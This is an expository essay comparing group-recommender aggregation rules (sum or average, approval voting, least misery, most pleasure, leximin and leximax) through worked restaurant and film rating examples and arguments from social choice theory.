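A member who gives two items the same rating doesn't affect their order. Eli rates both W and Z 3, so Z leads W by 12 points with or without Eli's ratings. The lead would be the same if Eli rated both items 10.

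Harsanyi used a similar property, called separability, in another argument for the sum. Separability means that if a choice affects only two people, which option is better shouldn't depend on how everyone else is doing. Marcus Fleming proved in 1952 that, given some technical conditions and at least three people, a group that satisfies separability must rank options by a sum of one score per person. As with Harsanyi's utilities, these scores need not be the ratings themselves, and could be their square roots. People who object to gaps between members would reject separability, because how urgent it is to raise Dee from 4 to 5 may depend on whether the others are at 4 or at 9.

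### Unusual tastes, large groups and cautious raters

According to Masthoff, the rule's main disadvantage is that a viewer with minority tastes might always lose out. The rule calculates each choice afresh, so a viewer who lost out last week gets no advantage this week.

The problem gets worse in larger groups because each member has less influence on the average. On a scale from 1 to 10, one member can change an item's average by at most 1.8 points in a group of five and 0.45 points in a group of twenty. Ten people who each prefer one film by a single point outweigh one person who rates it 1 and the alternative 10.

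Cautious raters have even less influence. Dee's ratings vary by at most 2 points across restaurants, while Ben's vary by up to 7, so the sum gives Dee too little weight if the two feel equally strongly.

### When ratings are missing

*Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci, 2023) describes the additive rule as summing the members' ratings "if available", and gives the average as one way to implement it. When some ratings are missing, the sum and the average can rank the options differently. This happens in the restaurant example if only Ana has rated W, and Cam and Eli haven't rated Z.

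| | Ana | Ben | Cam | Dee | Eli | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | – | – | – | – | 10 | **10** |
| X | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **25** | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | **25** | 5 |
| Z | 9 | 9 | – | 4 | – | 22 | 7.3 |

X and Y now tie on the sum, and W wins on the average. Neither method picks Z, which wins easily when everyone has rated everything. The sum in effect counts a missing rating as 0, which is worse than the lowest rating anyone can give, so it favours items that many members have rated. The average treats members who haven't rated an item as if they agreed with those who have, so one member's high rating can decide the recommendation.

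Missing ratings can also put a dominated item ahead of the item that dominates it. If Ana had rated W 9, Z would dominate W on the full ratings, but W would still have the higher average on the available ratings, 9 against 7.3. Predicting the missing ratings before adding them avoids both errors if the predictions are good. A system that can't predict them could at least leave items rated by only one or two members out of the ranking.

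### Who should count for more

The weighted form of the rule multiplies each member's rating by a weight before adding, so the score of item i is the sum of w(u) × r(u, i). The best-known example is INTRIGUE, which Ardissono, Goy and colleagues (2003) built to recommend sights and itineraries around Turin to mixed groups, such as families with children and elderly people. It divided a tour party into subgroups and, by Masthoff's account, weighted each one by its size and "relevance", which was higher for children and disabled people.

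Weighting subgroups by size counts each person equally, but weighting them by relevance can change which option wins. Suppose four adults rate a museum 8 and a park 6, while two children rate the museum 4 and the park 7. With equal weights, the museum wins, 40 to 38. If each child's rating counts double, the park wins, 52 to 48.

One reason to give some people's ratings more weight is that the ratings may understate what is at stake for them. A site with poor access may spoil a wheelchair user's day but lower their rating by only a few points, and a higher weight corrects for this. Such a weight is compatible with equal concern for everyone. Greaves makes the related point that Harsanyi's theorem can't by itself show that everyone's well-being counts equally, because each person's utilities have their own arbitrary unit.

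Other reasons for unequal weights explicitly violate anonymity. Masthoff suggests that John might deserve more say on his birthday, and that a child who has to go to bed early should count for more while still watching. These weights depend on the occasion, and the other members can expect their own turn at having more say.

A fixed weight is a poor way to protect whoever is worst off, however, because it doesn't depend on how well a person is doing. A child's move from 9 to 10 gets the same extra weight as a move from 1 to 2. Adding the square roots of the ratings would be better, since it makes gains at the bottom of the scale count for more.

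Normalising ratings can also give members unequal weights by accident. *Group Recommender Systems* (Masthoff, 2015) includes a formula that multiplies each member's ratings by the average member's total and divides them by that member's own total. Ana's four restaurant ratings add up to 30 and Eli's to 12, so if the system applied this formula before adding, each of Eli's points would count two and a half times as much as each of Ana's. That is reasonable if Eli is a harsh marker, but not if Eli dislikes most of these restaurants.

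### The utilitarian reply to the minority

Dee and Eli can fairly complain that Z suits the other three. A utilitarian would answer that switching to X would give Dee and Eli 3 more points in total and the others 12 fewer. To prefer X, the group would have to value a point for Dee or Eli more than four times as much as a point for anyone else, which seems hard to justify.

Harsanyi's impartial observer argument, first published in 1953, also supports choosing the highest total. If you chose the restaurant from behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being any of the five people, your expected rating would be 6.8 at Z, 5 at X or Y, and 4.4 at W.

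Adding ratings also protects minorities in a way that majority voting does not. If three people rate one film 6 and another 5, while two people rate them 1 and 9, the majority prefers the first film but the second has the higher total, 33 to 20. The sum can also favour equality. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that when people are identical except in name and each extra unit of income is worth less to them than the last, equal incomes give the highest total. But this is little help to Eli, because a group can't divide one evening at Z into equal shares of enjoyment.

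All of these replies treat points as amounts of welfare. If Eli's 3 at Z stands for a miserable evening and Ben's 9 for a pleasant one that he would hardly miss, the 12 points gained may be worth less than the 3 lost. The scale also limits how much harm a rating can show. If Eli is allergic to most of the menu at Y, he still can't rate it below 1, only five points below the others' lukewarm 6. No choice of weights for the group as a whole can recover harm that the scale can't record, so the system has to ask about it separately and remove Y before adding the ratings. The rule called average without misery similarly excludes items that any member rates below a set level.

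## Approval voting: the most ratings above a threshold

Approval voting comes from elections, where voters decide for themselves which candidates they approve of. A group recommender usually sets the approval threshold for its users. When it does, much of the theory behind the rule no longer applies.

### Voters who draw their own line

In *Approval Voting*, Brams and Fishburn (1978) examined the rule as a way to run elections with three or more candidates. Voters may vote for as many candidates as they like, with at most one vote for each, and the candidate with the most votes wins. One of their examples is the 1970 race for a Senate seat in New York. The conservative James Buckley won with 39% of the vote, while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, got 37% and 24%. Under approval voting, many liberals could have voted for both Ottinger and Goodell. Brams and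 Fishburn cite an estimate that Goodell would have received about 59% approval, and the other two about 55% each.

Brams and Fishburn also worked out which candidates a voter should approve. They call a ballot admissible if no other ballot is at least as good for the voter whatever the other voters do, and better in some cases. An admissible ballot includes all of the voter's favourites, none of their least favourites, and any or none of the candidates in between. Someone who ranks four candidates a, b, c, d from best to worst has four admissible ballots: a alone; a and b; a and c; or a, b and c.

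A voter who ranks the candidates a, b, c, d from best to worst can sometimes do best by approving a and c but not b. Suppose all the other voters belong to two camps, one approving a and b and the other approving c and d. The larger camp's two candidates tie for the lead, and a vote for a and c breaks either tie in favor of the candidate the voter prefers. Brams and Fishburn call this ballot insincere because it approves c but leaves out b, whom the voter likes better.

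### When honest voting is safe

Some voters have dichotomous preferences, meaning they see candidates only as acceptable or unacceptable and have no preferences within either class. Their only admissible ballot approves every acceptable candidate and no one else. Approving an unacceptable candidate could only help that candidate win, and leaving out an acceptable one could only hurt that candidate's chances. These voters therefore can't do better by voting dishonestly, even if they know how everyone else has voted.

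With three classes of candidate, voters must make a tactical decision about whether to approve the middle class, but every admissible ballot is still sincere. With four or more classes, an insincere ballot can help the voter. Brams and Fishburn compared approval voting with every other system in which voters choose candidates without ranking them and the rules limit how many they may choose. Only approval voting ensures that dichotomous voters can't hurt themselves by voting honestly and that all voters with three classes vote sincerely.

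If everyone's preferences are dichotomous, the approval winner also never loses a majority vote against another candidate. If x has at least as many approvals as y, then at least as many voters approve only x as approve only y. These voters prefer the candidate they approve, and everyone else is indifferent between the two.

These guarantees weaken quickly when voters have more than two levels of preference. Peters (2021), in *Approval Voting*, a lecture for a course on democracy, gives an example in which two voters rank five candidates a-b-c-d-e and b-d-e-a-c. If both vote sincerely but can set their approval thresholds anywhere, any of the five can win or tie for first. In the restaurant example, Dee and Eli each have three levels of liking and the others have four, which is why Ana, Ben and Cam could gain by withholding approval from Y.

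### Axioms for counting approvals

Peter Fishburn also looked for conditions that only approval voting meets. Nathan (2023), in *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting*, states three that are enough:

- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, the winners are the items that voter approves.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters have some winners in common, those items, and no others, win when the groups vote together.
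- Cancellation: if every item has the same number of approvals, they all tie.

The original proof also assumed neutrality, meaning that the items' names don't matter, but a later proof didn't need that assumption. Cancellation rules out systems that give each approval less weight on longer ballots. In satisfaction approval voting, for instance, each voter has one point to divide equally among the items they approve. If one voter approves only a and another approves b and c, each item has one approval, but a gets a full point while b and c get half a point each.

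A condition called disjoint equality can replace cancellation. It requires that if two voters approve no item in common, every item that either approves ties. Peters gives a short proof that approval voting is the only rule that satisfies disjoint equality, faithfulness and consistency. Suppose some other rule elects c but not b, although b has the most approvals. The proof adds a new voter as a partner for each voter who doesn't approve both b and c. If the original voter approves one of the two, the partner approves only the other. If the original voter approves neither, the partner approves only b and c. By disjoint equality, each pair elects both b and c. By faithfulness, so does each voter who approves both. By consistency, both therefore win in the enlarged group.

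Among the partners alone, at least as many approve only c as approve only b, because b originally had at least as many approvals as c. So c is among the partners' winners. The original voters also elected c, but not b, so by consistency b can't win in the enlarged group, which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that no item with fewer approvals can win.

Other sets of axioms also lead to approval voting. Vorsatz shows in *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences* that, for dichotomous voters, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, is safe from strategic voting and responds strictly to added support. Brandl and Peters give eight characterizations in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, all of which use consistency. All these results start from a set of approvals, so none shows how a system should turn Dee's ratings of 4, 5 and 6 into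 a yes or a no.

### When the system draws the line

Brams and Fishburn's paper includes an early attempt to turn ratings into approvals. After the 1968 presidential election, a survey asked Americans to rate how warmly they felt towards the three main candidates on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer". Kiewiet converted these ratings and the respondents' reported votes into approvals in two ways. The first gave Richard Nixon 69.8% approval and Hubert Humphrey 60.8%. The second assumed that voters would use their approvals to choose between these two front-runners, and it gave Nixon 53.4% and Humphrey 46.6%. Nixon won both times, but his approval differed by 16 points depending on how Kiewiet defined approval.

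In a small group, changing the threshold can easily change the winner. The table shows the approval winners for the restaurant example and for Masthoff's three viewers and ten items.

| Threshold | Restaurant example | Masthoff's table |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | X | D, E, F, G, H and J tie |
| 6 | Y | D, E, F, H and J tie |
| 7 | Z | E and F tie |
| 8 | Z | F |
| 9 | Z | A, E and F tie |
| 10 | W | A |

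Masthoff works through two of these cases, ratings "higher than 5" and higher than 6, which are thresholds of 6 and 7 here. She uses the lower one because it counts every item a viewer likes at least a little. At a threshold of 10, A wins even though Adam rates it 1.

A shared threshold can also leave some members with no influence on the result. A ballot that approves everything or nothing can't affect the outcome, and Brams and Fishburn show that it is never admissible for a voter who has a preference. But the system can easily cast such a ballot for a member. At every threshold from 1 to 10, at least one of the five members has no influence on the choice. For example, Ana approves all four restaurants at a threshold of 5, Eli approves none at 6, and neither Dee nor Eli approves any from 7 to 9.

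The system could give each member a separate threshold, such as their own average rating. Z then wins with four approvals, against three for Y and two each for W and X. This lets a harsh marker's low ratings count as approvals, but it also counts Eli's 3 for Z as an approval, and Eli may not approve of Z.

A reviewer of *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* objects mainly to the rule's threshold. In the reviewer's example, five voters grade two candidates. A gets "acceptable" three times and "good" twice. B gets "poor", "acceptable", "good", "good" and "very good". If approval means at least acceptable, A wins five to four. If it means at least good, B wins three to two. The reviewer concludes that approval voting gives arbitrary outcomes.

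Sometimes the choice itself supplies a threshold. Friends choosing a restaurant can ask who would be willing to come, and the answer is meaningful whatever ratings they would give. A threshold of 6 out of 10 is a guess at that answer. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues' threshold of 3 out of 5 is slightly more generous, because 3 is the middle of their scale, while 6 is just above the middle of a scale from 1 to 10. *Consensus vs. Dissent* also applies a preset threshold to ratings from 1 to 5. Only four thresholds on that scale, 2 to 5, can separate one item from another, so moving the threshold by one point makes a large difference.

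### One table of counts behind all four rules

We can see how the four rules are related by counting how many members rated each restaurant at or above each threshold from 1 to 10.

| Level | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
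| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 25 | 25 | 34 |

Approval voting reads a single row. With a threshold of 6, it compares 1, 0, 4 and 3, and picks Y.

Additive utilitarian adds up each column. A rating of 6 reaches levels 1 to 6, so it adds one to exactly six of the counts. The total of an item's counts is therefore the sum of its ratings. If N(i, k) is the number of members who rate item i at k or higher, then for whole-number ratings from 1 to 10:

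sum of r(u, i) over all members u = N(i, 1) + N(i, 2) + … + N(i, 10)

Least misery scores each item by the highest level that every member's rating reaches, which is the last row where the count is 5. That is level 2 for W, 5 for X, 1 for Y and 3 for Z, so X wins. Most pleasure uses the highest level that any member's rating reaches, which is the last row where the count is above zero. That is 10 for W, 5 for X, 6 for Y and 9 for Z, so W wins.

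Approval voting can pick the same winner as least misery or most pleasure if the threshold depends on the ratings. In the restaurant example, the highest of the items' lowest ratings is 5, and with a threshold of 5 approval voting picks X, as least misery does. If the threshold is the highest rating in the table, approval voting picks the most-pleasure winner with the most top ratings. In Masthoff's table, A, E and I tie under most pleasure, but A wins under approval voting with a threshold of 10 because it has two 10s and the others have one each.

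If a designer considers every level from 1 to 10 equally likely to be the right threshold, an item's expected number of approvals is a tenth of its total rating: 3.4 for Z, 2.5 for X and Y, and 2.2 for W. Ranking items by expected approvals then gives the same order as ranking them by the sum. The sum gives all ten levels equal weight, while approval voting puts all the weight on one. A designer who thinks some levels matter more can weight the approval counts at each level before adding them. For example, adding the square roots of the ratings gives the most weight to the lowest levels.

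Z's count is at least as high as W's at every level except 10, where W leads only because of Ana's single top rating.

### Ties and dominated items

With five members, approval voting has only six possible scores, from 0 to 5, while the sum of five ratings from 1 to 10 can take 46 values. Ties are therefore common, and they can include items that are clearly worse than others. In Masthoff's table with a threshold of 6, five items tie, including F and J, even though all three viewers rate F higher than J. F also dominates two other tied items, D and H, so a system that picks among the five at random has a three in five chance of choosing an item that F dominates.

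A dominated item can tie for first place but never win alone, because no member can approve it without also approving the item that dominates it. Breaking ties by the sum of ratings excludes dominated items, which in this case leaves E and F.

A finer rating scale prevents fewer ties under approval voting than under the other three rules. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) used ratings from 0 to 100 instead of a ten-point scale to reduce ties among as many as 75 items. The finer scale makes equal sums, minimums and maximums less likely, but approval voting still counts only whether each rating is above the threshold.

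Approval voting doesn't always produce the most ties. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, note that least misery and most pleasure are especially prone to long lists of tied items when there are many ratings. The number of ties also depends on group size. Suppose 50 items have random ratings from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or higher counts as approval. In a group of two, an average of 12 or 13 items are approved by both members and tie for first place. In a group of eight, fewer than two items on average get seven or more approvals, while 28 or 29 get at least one 10 and tie under most pleasure.

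### Strong feelings and unhappy minorities

With a threshold of 6, approval voting selects Y, although four of the five members rate Z higher. Ana, Ben and Cam approve both restaurants and Eli approves neither, so their preference for Z does not affect the result. Dee, the only member who prefers Y, decides it by approving Y (rated 6) but not Z (rated 4). If all members had dichotomous preferences, the approval winner could not lose a majority vote to another restaurant.

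Y also leaves Eli with a dinner that he rates 1. Delić and Masthoff, in *Group Recommender Systems Tutorial*, describe approval voting as choosing alternatives that are "not strongly disliked", and Masthoff says it is meant to favour moderate ones. These descriptions fit how the rule treats a majority. Brams (1988), in *Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?*, explains that approval voting tends to stop a relatively extreme candidate who has the largest block of supporters but whom most voters can't stand. It doesn't protect a minority in this way, because an item that most members find just good enough can win however much the others hate it.

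*Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting* (Balinski and Laraki, 2020), which defends a rival method with more grades, argues that two grades are too few for voters to express their opinions. It also reports experiments showing that "Approve" is not the opposite of "Disapprove". Eli, for instance, doesn't quite approve of X but would presumably refuse to go to Y.

Lowering the threshold to 2 would take account of Eli's objection, because Y would then have four approvals, but W, X and Z would tie with five each. A system can instead remove any restaurant that someone rates 1 and then count approvals with a threshold of 6. The group would then go to Z.

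### The case for a yes or a no

Defenders of approval voting reply that simple answers are easier to give. For four restaurants, a member has 16 possible sets of approvals, against 10,000 possible sets of ratings. Brams and Fishburn argue that ranking the candidates is too complicated, and unnecessary when there is only one winner. They don't measure the effort involved, but they cite a survey in which 225 Pennsylvania voters received sample ballots for the 1976 presidential primaries, with eight candidates from each party. Of those who voted, 72% supported two, three or four candidates. Most of them therefore used the freedom to approve several, though this doesn't show whether they found it easier than rating.

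Simple answers are also easier to compare. If Pete and Tim both say they would come to a restaurant, they have agreed to the same thing, even if they use the rating scale differently.

Both advantages depend on asking members directly which items they approve of. If a system instead converts ratings it already has or has predicted, members save no effort, and any differences in how they used the scale carry over into the approvals. The conversion does make some prediction errors harmless. With a threshold of 6, predicting 8 instead of 9 changes nothing, but predicting 5.9 instead of 6.1 removes an approval.

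Peters reports a poll, itself conducted by approval voting, that asked voting theorists for the best rule to elect a town's mayor. Approval voting came first, and range voting, which adds up ratings, came near the bottom. But a mayoral election differs from five friends choosing a restaurant. It has many voters, some with good reason to exaggerate, and no one can ask them all how they feel about each candidate, whereas the friends can ask Eli what is wrong with Y.

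## Least misery: the best worst rating

Least misery judges an item by the member who likes it least. According to Masthoff, PolyLens used it on the assumption that people who go to a film together tend to form small groups, and that a small group is as happy as its least happy member. Chao, Balthrop and Forrest (2005) point out in *Adaptive Radio* that PolyLens would therefore recommend a film that everyone finds barely acceptable over one that a single person would hate and the rest would love.

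PolyLens extended MovieLens, a website that recommends films to individuals. According to *The Visual Decision Maker* (Regan, Drucker and colleagues, 2002), users formed groups, invited others to join and looked at the group's recommendations on their own computers. O'Connor and colleagues ran a nine-month trial with 819 users and studied usage logs and surveys. Users valued the group recommendations and liked being able to invite non-members by email. They were also willing to give up some privacy. Jameson reports that more than 90% of those surveyed had no concerns about other members seeing their predicted ratings.

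These findings show that people wanted group recommendations, but they provide little evidence about least misery. Three years later, Masthoff noted that nobody had investigated how effective PolyLens's rule was, or what effect a different rule would have had.

### If one bad mood spoils the evening

The PolyLens assumption could be a factual claim that one bored or upset friend spoils the evening for everyone. If all five members end up as happy as the least happy one, the group's total happiness is five times the lowest rating, so a utilitarian would choose the same restaurant as under least misery.

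X can win even if the effect is only partial. If each member's enjoyment falls halfway from their own rating to the lowest rating in the group, the totals are 25 for X, 24.5 for Z, 16 for W and 15 for Y. X overtakes Z when enjoyment falls more than 9/19 of the way, or about 47%.

Experiments are needed to test whether moods spread this strongly. Masthoff asks whether viewers' satisfaction depends on how satisfied their friends are, and notes that the effect could also be negative. A jealous child may enjoy a programme less because a sibling enjoys it more.

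The assumption could also be a moral claim. Even if moods don't spread, perhaps a group should judge its options by how the worst-off member does. This is the maximin principle, under which the group chooses the option whose lowest rating is highest.

### From two people in conflict to leximin

Peter Hammond's 1976 equity axiom applies to conflicts between two people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cam don't mind which of two films the group sees. Dee rates the first film 3 and the second 2, while Eli rates them 4 and 10. Dee is worse off than Eli whichever film they see, so the axiom follows Dee's preference and ranks the first film higher, even though Eli loses 6 points and Dee gains only 1.

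Some people may accept this when only one person has to give way, but applying the axiom repeatedly also lets one member override several others. In the table below, the first and last rows are the real restaurants Z and X, and the three rows between them are imaginary.

| | Ana | Ben | Cam | Dee | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Step 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Step 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
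| Step 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| X | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In each step, Eli gains half a point and someone better off loses 4, so each step is an improvement under Hammond's axiom. The last row is better still by strong Pareto, because Dee and Eli gain and nobody loses. X must therefore rank above Z. In *Equity in Two Person Situations*, Hammond (1979) proves a general result of this kind: under independence, a standard of equity that applies to every conflict between two people also applies to choices that affect the whole group.

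The axiom leads to a refined version of least misery called leximin, short for lexical maximin. To compare two items, we sort each item's ratings from lowest to highest. The item with the higher lowest rating wins. If the lowest ratings are equal, we compare the second-lowest, and so on until we find a difference.

d’Aspremont and Gevers, drawing on Hammond's argument, prove that leximin is the only way to rank items that satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and the equity axiom. They call the axiom "extremist" and describe the result as a kind of dictatorship. The dictator isn't a particular person but a position: whoever is worst off among those the choice affects.

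Their derivation of leximin from comparisons of levels but not of gains doesn't assume the axiom. If a group can compare only levels, ignores members who are indifferent between all the items, and accepts the other three conditions, it must either always side with the worse-off person in two-person conflicts or always side with the better-off person. A minimal requirement of equity rules out always siding with the better-off person. A group that wants a compromise between Dee's 1 point and Eli's 6 therefore has to compare gains.

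### What leximin repairs

Simple least misery uses only each item's lowest rating, so it often produces ties. In Masthoff's table, items D, H and J each have a lowest rating of 6 and share third place.

| | John | Adam | Mary | In ascending order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 8 | 9 | 6 | 6, 8, 9 |
| J | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6, 8, 8 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 7 | 6, 7, 9 |

H dominates J because John and Mary rate them equally and Adam rates H higher. Least misery still ties them, so a random tie-break could put J first. Leximin puts D last because its second-lowest rating is 7 instead of 8, and it puts H above J because of Adam's 9. Under leximin, an item can never tie with one that dominates it.

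Leximin also breaks the four-way tie that results when all five diners give a 1 to every restaurant except their favourite. It picks Z, the only restaurant with two ratings above 1.

But leximin changes nothing when the lowest ratings differ, as they do for the four restaurants on honest ratings, so X still wins.

### One member against all the others

Masthoff's main objection to least misery is that a minority can dictate to the group. If one person dislikes something that everybody else really wants to see, the group will never see it. In her example, Adam's rating of 1 puts item A last under both least misery and leximin, despite two ratings of 10. A member can also use this power dishonestly, as Ben did to get Z.

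The number of people who prefer another restaurant doesn't affect the result. Suppose fifty more people join the five diners, and each rates Z 9 and X 5. Z's lead on the sum grows from 9 points to 209, but least misery still picks X because Eli rates Z 3. Nobody in this group of 55 rates X above 5, so the rule picks a restaurant that none of them approves of.

Chao and colleagues installed Adaptive Radio, a music server, in their office. Anyone who disliked a song could press a "censor" button, and the system would not play that song, or anything else from the same album, while that person was logged on. It chose at random from the remaining songs. This works like least misery with only two ratings, rejected and not rejected.

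The four most regular users had each rejected between 45 and 117 songs. With only one of them present, the system blocked between 27% and 52% of its songs. With all four present, it blocked 1,498 of its 1,862 songs, or 80%. Most of the albums nobody had rejected were jazz or folk, including Simon and Garfunkel. Chao and colleagues admit that the music tended to be bland, perhaps not much different from the background music of a typical workplace.

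### Why larger groups find it harder

A simple model shows how quickly the lowest rating falls as a group grows. Suppose n members rate an item independently, and each rating is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The lowest rating is above x only if all n ratings are above x, which has probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Adding up this probability over all values of x gives the expected lowest rating:

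expected lowest rating = ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ dx = 1/(n + 1)

The highest rating is above x unless all n ratings are at or below x, which has probability xⁿ. Therefore:

expected highest rating = ∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

| Members | Expected lowest | Expected highest | The same on a scale from 1 to 10 | Items out of 50 with no rating below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 4.0 and 7.0 | 12.5 |
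| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 2.5 and 8.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.8 and 9.2 | 0.05 |

The expected average rating stays at 0.5 whatever the size of the group. With two members and 50 items, least misery can choose from about a dozen items that neither person rates in the lower half of the scale. With ten members, there is usually no such item, so the rule chooses between items by how much the least happy person dislikes each one.

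Larger groups also make the rule more vulnerable to prediction errors, because one badly underestimated rating is enough to block a film that everyone would have enjoyed. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of badly underestimating any one member's rating of a film, and the errors are independent. The chance that it does so for at least one member is 19% for a couple, 41% for a group of five and 65% for a group of ten.

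Real groups usually do better than the model because friends tend to have similar tastes. If all members agreed on every item's rating, the lowest rating wouldn't fall as the group grew. Adaptive Radio's users, for example, mostly agreed that they didn't want fast or hard music while working.

Bourke, McCarthy and Smyth (2011), in *Using Social Ties in Group Recommendation*, tested six rules on 846 groups of three, five or ten people, built around 94 Facebook users. Least misery chose lower-scoring items than most pleasure did, but its results fell less sharply in larger groups. This doesn't contradict the model, because the researchers measured the members' average predicted interest in the chosen item, not the lowest. They also had only lists of the films and programmes in people's profiles, not ratings, and they didn't ask the groups what they thought of the choices.

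### Rawls and the choice of a film

The best-known argument for giving priority to the worst off concerns the design of a society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls denies that greater advantages for many can make up for sacrifices imposed on a few. He asks which principles people would agree on if they didn't know their own place in society or their own talents. One result is the difference principle, which judges institutions by how well the least advantaged do under them. To break ties, Rawls favours the leximin version.

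Harsanyi's impartial observer, in a similar position, preferred Z for its higher expected rating. Someone who applied maximin would choose X, as if certain to be the person who liked the restaurant least. Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that this is an irrational way to deal with risk. Maximin would require a New Yorker to turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious, badly paid one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash.

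Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replies that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and defends the standard of fairness on separate grounds. But Harsanyi has another example that involves no gamble. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with it. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug because they are worse off, although it would do the other patient far more good.

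Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and isn't meant to tell doctors how to treat their patients. Harsanyi called this defence inept. He argued that a country allocating medical resources faces the same choice with hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked at what number of people one moral principle could possibly replace another.

Neither side of this dispute supports least misery for small groups, because Rawls's principle doesn't apply to five friends choosing a film if he is right about scale, and it fails for groups of any size if Harsanyi is right. The principle also protects the least advantaged members of a society, who have poor prospects in life, whereas the person who most dislikes tonight's film may be the richest and happiest of the group and may get their favourite film next week. Anyone who wants to use least misery for films or restaurants therefore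 needs reasons based on those settings.

### When a bad outcome is costly

The strongest such reasons apply when a low rating stands for a serious harm, or when an unhappy member may leave. If Eli would go home rather than eat at Z, the others would lose his company, and their 9s would no longer be accurate. In an office, people can't easily leave, but they can object to the music. Before Chao and colleagues installed Adaptive Radio, people rarely played music there, partly for fear of bothering their coworkers, so the alternative to bland music was mostly silence. The survey showed that users were happy with the system, and some discovered unfamiliar music that they came to like.

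These reasons justify a minimum standard more clearly than least misery. Suppose Eli will go to any restaurant he rates 3 or higher. He would then go to either X or Z, so the risk of losing him is no reason to prefer X. Average without misery, which sets such a minimum, would be enough. A defender of least misery could reply that nobody knows exactly where Eli's limit is, so a 5 is safer than a 3. Whether that extra safety is worth the 12 points Ana, Ben and Cam would lose depends on how likely Eli is to leave and how much the others would mind.

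*A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups* (2026) describes a system that gives priority only to members who can't adapt to the others. It uses least misery among these members to draw up a shortlist, then reorders the shortlist by the average rating of the members who can adapt. One advantage is that the result is easy to explain: the people who couldn't adapt came first, then everyone else. If Eli were the only member who couldn't adapt, a shortlist of three would contain X, W and Z, and the average rating of the other four would put Z first. With a shortlist of one, the whole group would go to X.

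## Most pleasure, and the rules between the extremes

Most pleasure scores each item by the highest rating any member gives it. The survey *Recent Developments in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes the rule as assuming that the most satisfied member represents the group's preference. In the restaurant example, that member is Ana, so the group goes to W.

### When one enthusiast is enough

Most pleasure guarantees that at least one person gets a favourite, because the highest rating in the table is also the top rating of the member who gave it. The other three rules can pick a compromise that is nobody's first choice. But the group can't choose which member gets a favourite, so the guarantee is little help when it wants to please a particular person, such as Dee on Dee's birthday.

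The rule can also work with very little information. Chao and colleagues describe GroupCast, which chose content for a public display. Finding interests that several people shared would have required longer profiles than anyone would fill in, so GroupCast showed something that interested one person, on the chance that others would like it too. A wrong guess does little harm here, because people can ignore the display.

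Enthusiasm may also spread. McCarthy and Anagnost (2002) report in their patent on MusicFX, *Member preference control of an environment*, that the system once played Chinese music when few people were in the fitness centre, and one of them wanted to learn more about the music. But the effect would have to be large to justify W. Suppose each member's enjoyment rises part of the way from their own rating to the highest rating in the group. W overtakes Z only if it rises more than 12/17 (about 71%) of the way. Bad moods had to spread only 47% of the way to justify X.

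Most pleasure is safest in a like-minded group. If no two members differ by more than one point on any item, everyone rates the winner within a point of the highest rating in the table, so nobody could gain more than a point from a different item. Least misery offers the same guarantee in such a group, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer most pleasure to least misery.

### Leximax and the axiom that excludes it

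Leximax refines most pleasure and is the mirror image of leximin. It compares two items by their highest ratings and, if those are equal, by their second-highest, and so on.

d’Aspremont and Gevers show that leximax is the only rule that satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and an "inequity principle", which reverses Hammond's equity axiom. When two members disagree and the rest are indifferent, the better-off one always wins. Suppose Dee rates one film 8 and another 1, while Eli rates them 9 and 10. The principle favours the second film, so Dee loses 7 points for Eli to gain 1. This lowers the total and widens the gap, so utilitarians and egalitarians can both object.

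When a group compares only levels, leximax satisfies all but one of the conditions that lead to leximin. d'Aspremont and Gevers exclude leximax with the last condition, minimal equity, which states that the rule is not leximax and which they say "requires no comments". Their proof therefore contains no argument against leximax, and anyone who rejects leximax has to appeal to cases like Dee and Eli's.

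### Ties at the top and generous raters

Simple most pleasure doesn't even satisfy strong Pareto. In Masthoff's table, three items tie for first place.

| | John | Adam | Mary | In descending order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10, 10, 1 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 9 | 10, 9, 7 |
| I | 10 | 3 | 7 | 10, 7, 3 |

E dominates I, because John rates them equally and the others prefer E, but a random tie-break would pick I one time in three. Leximax ranks E above I, but it also ranks A first, even though Adam rates A only 1.

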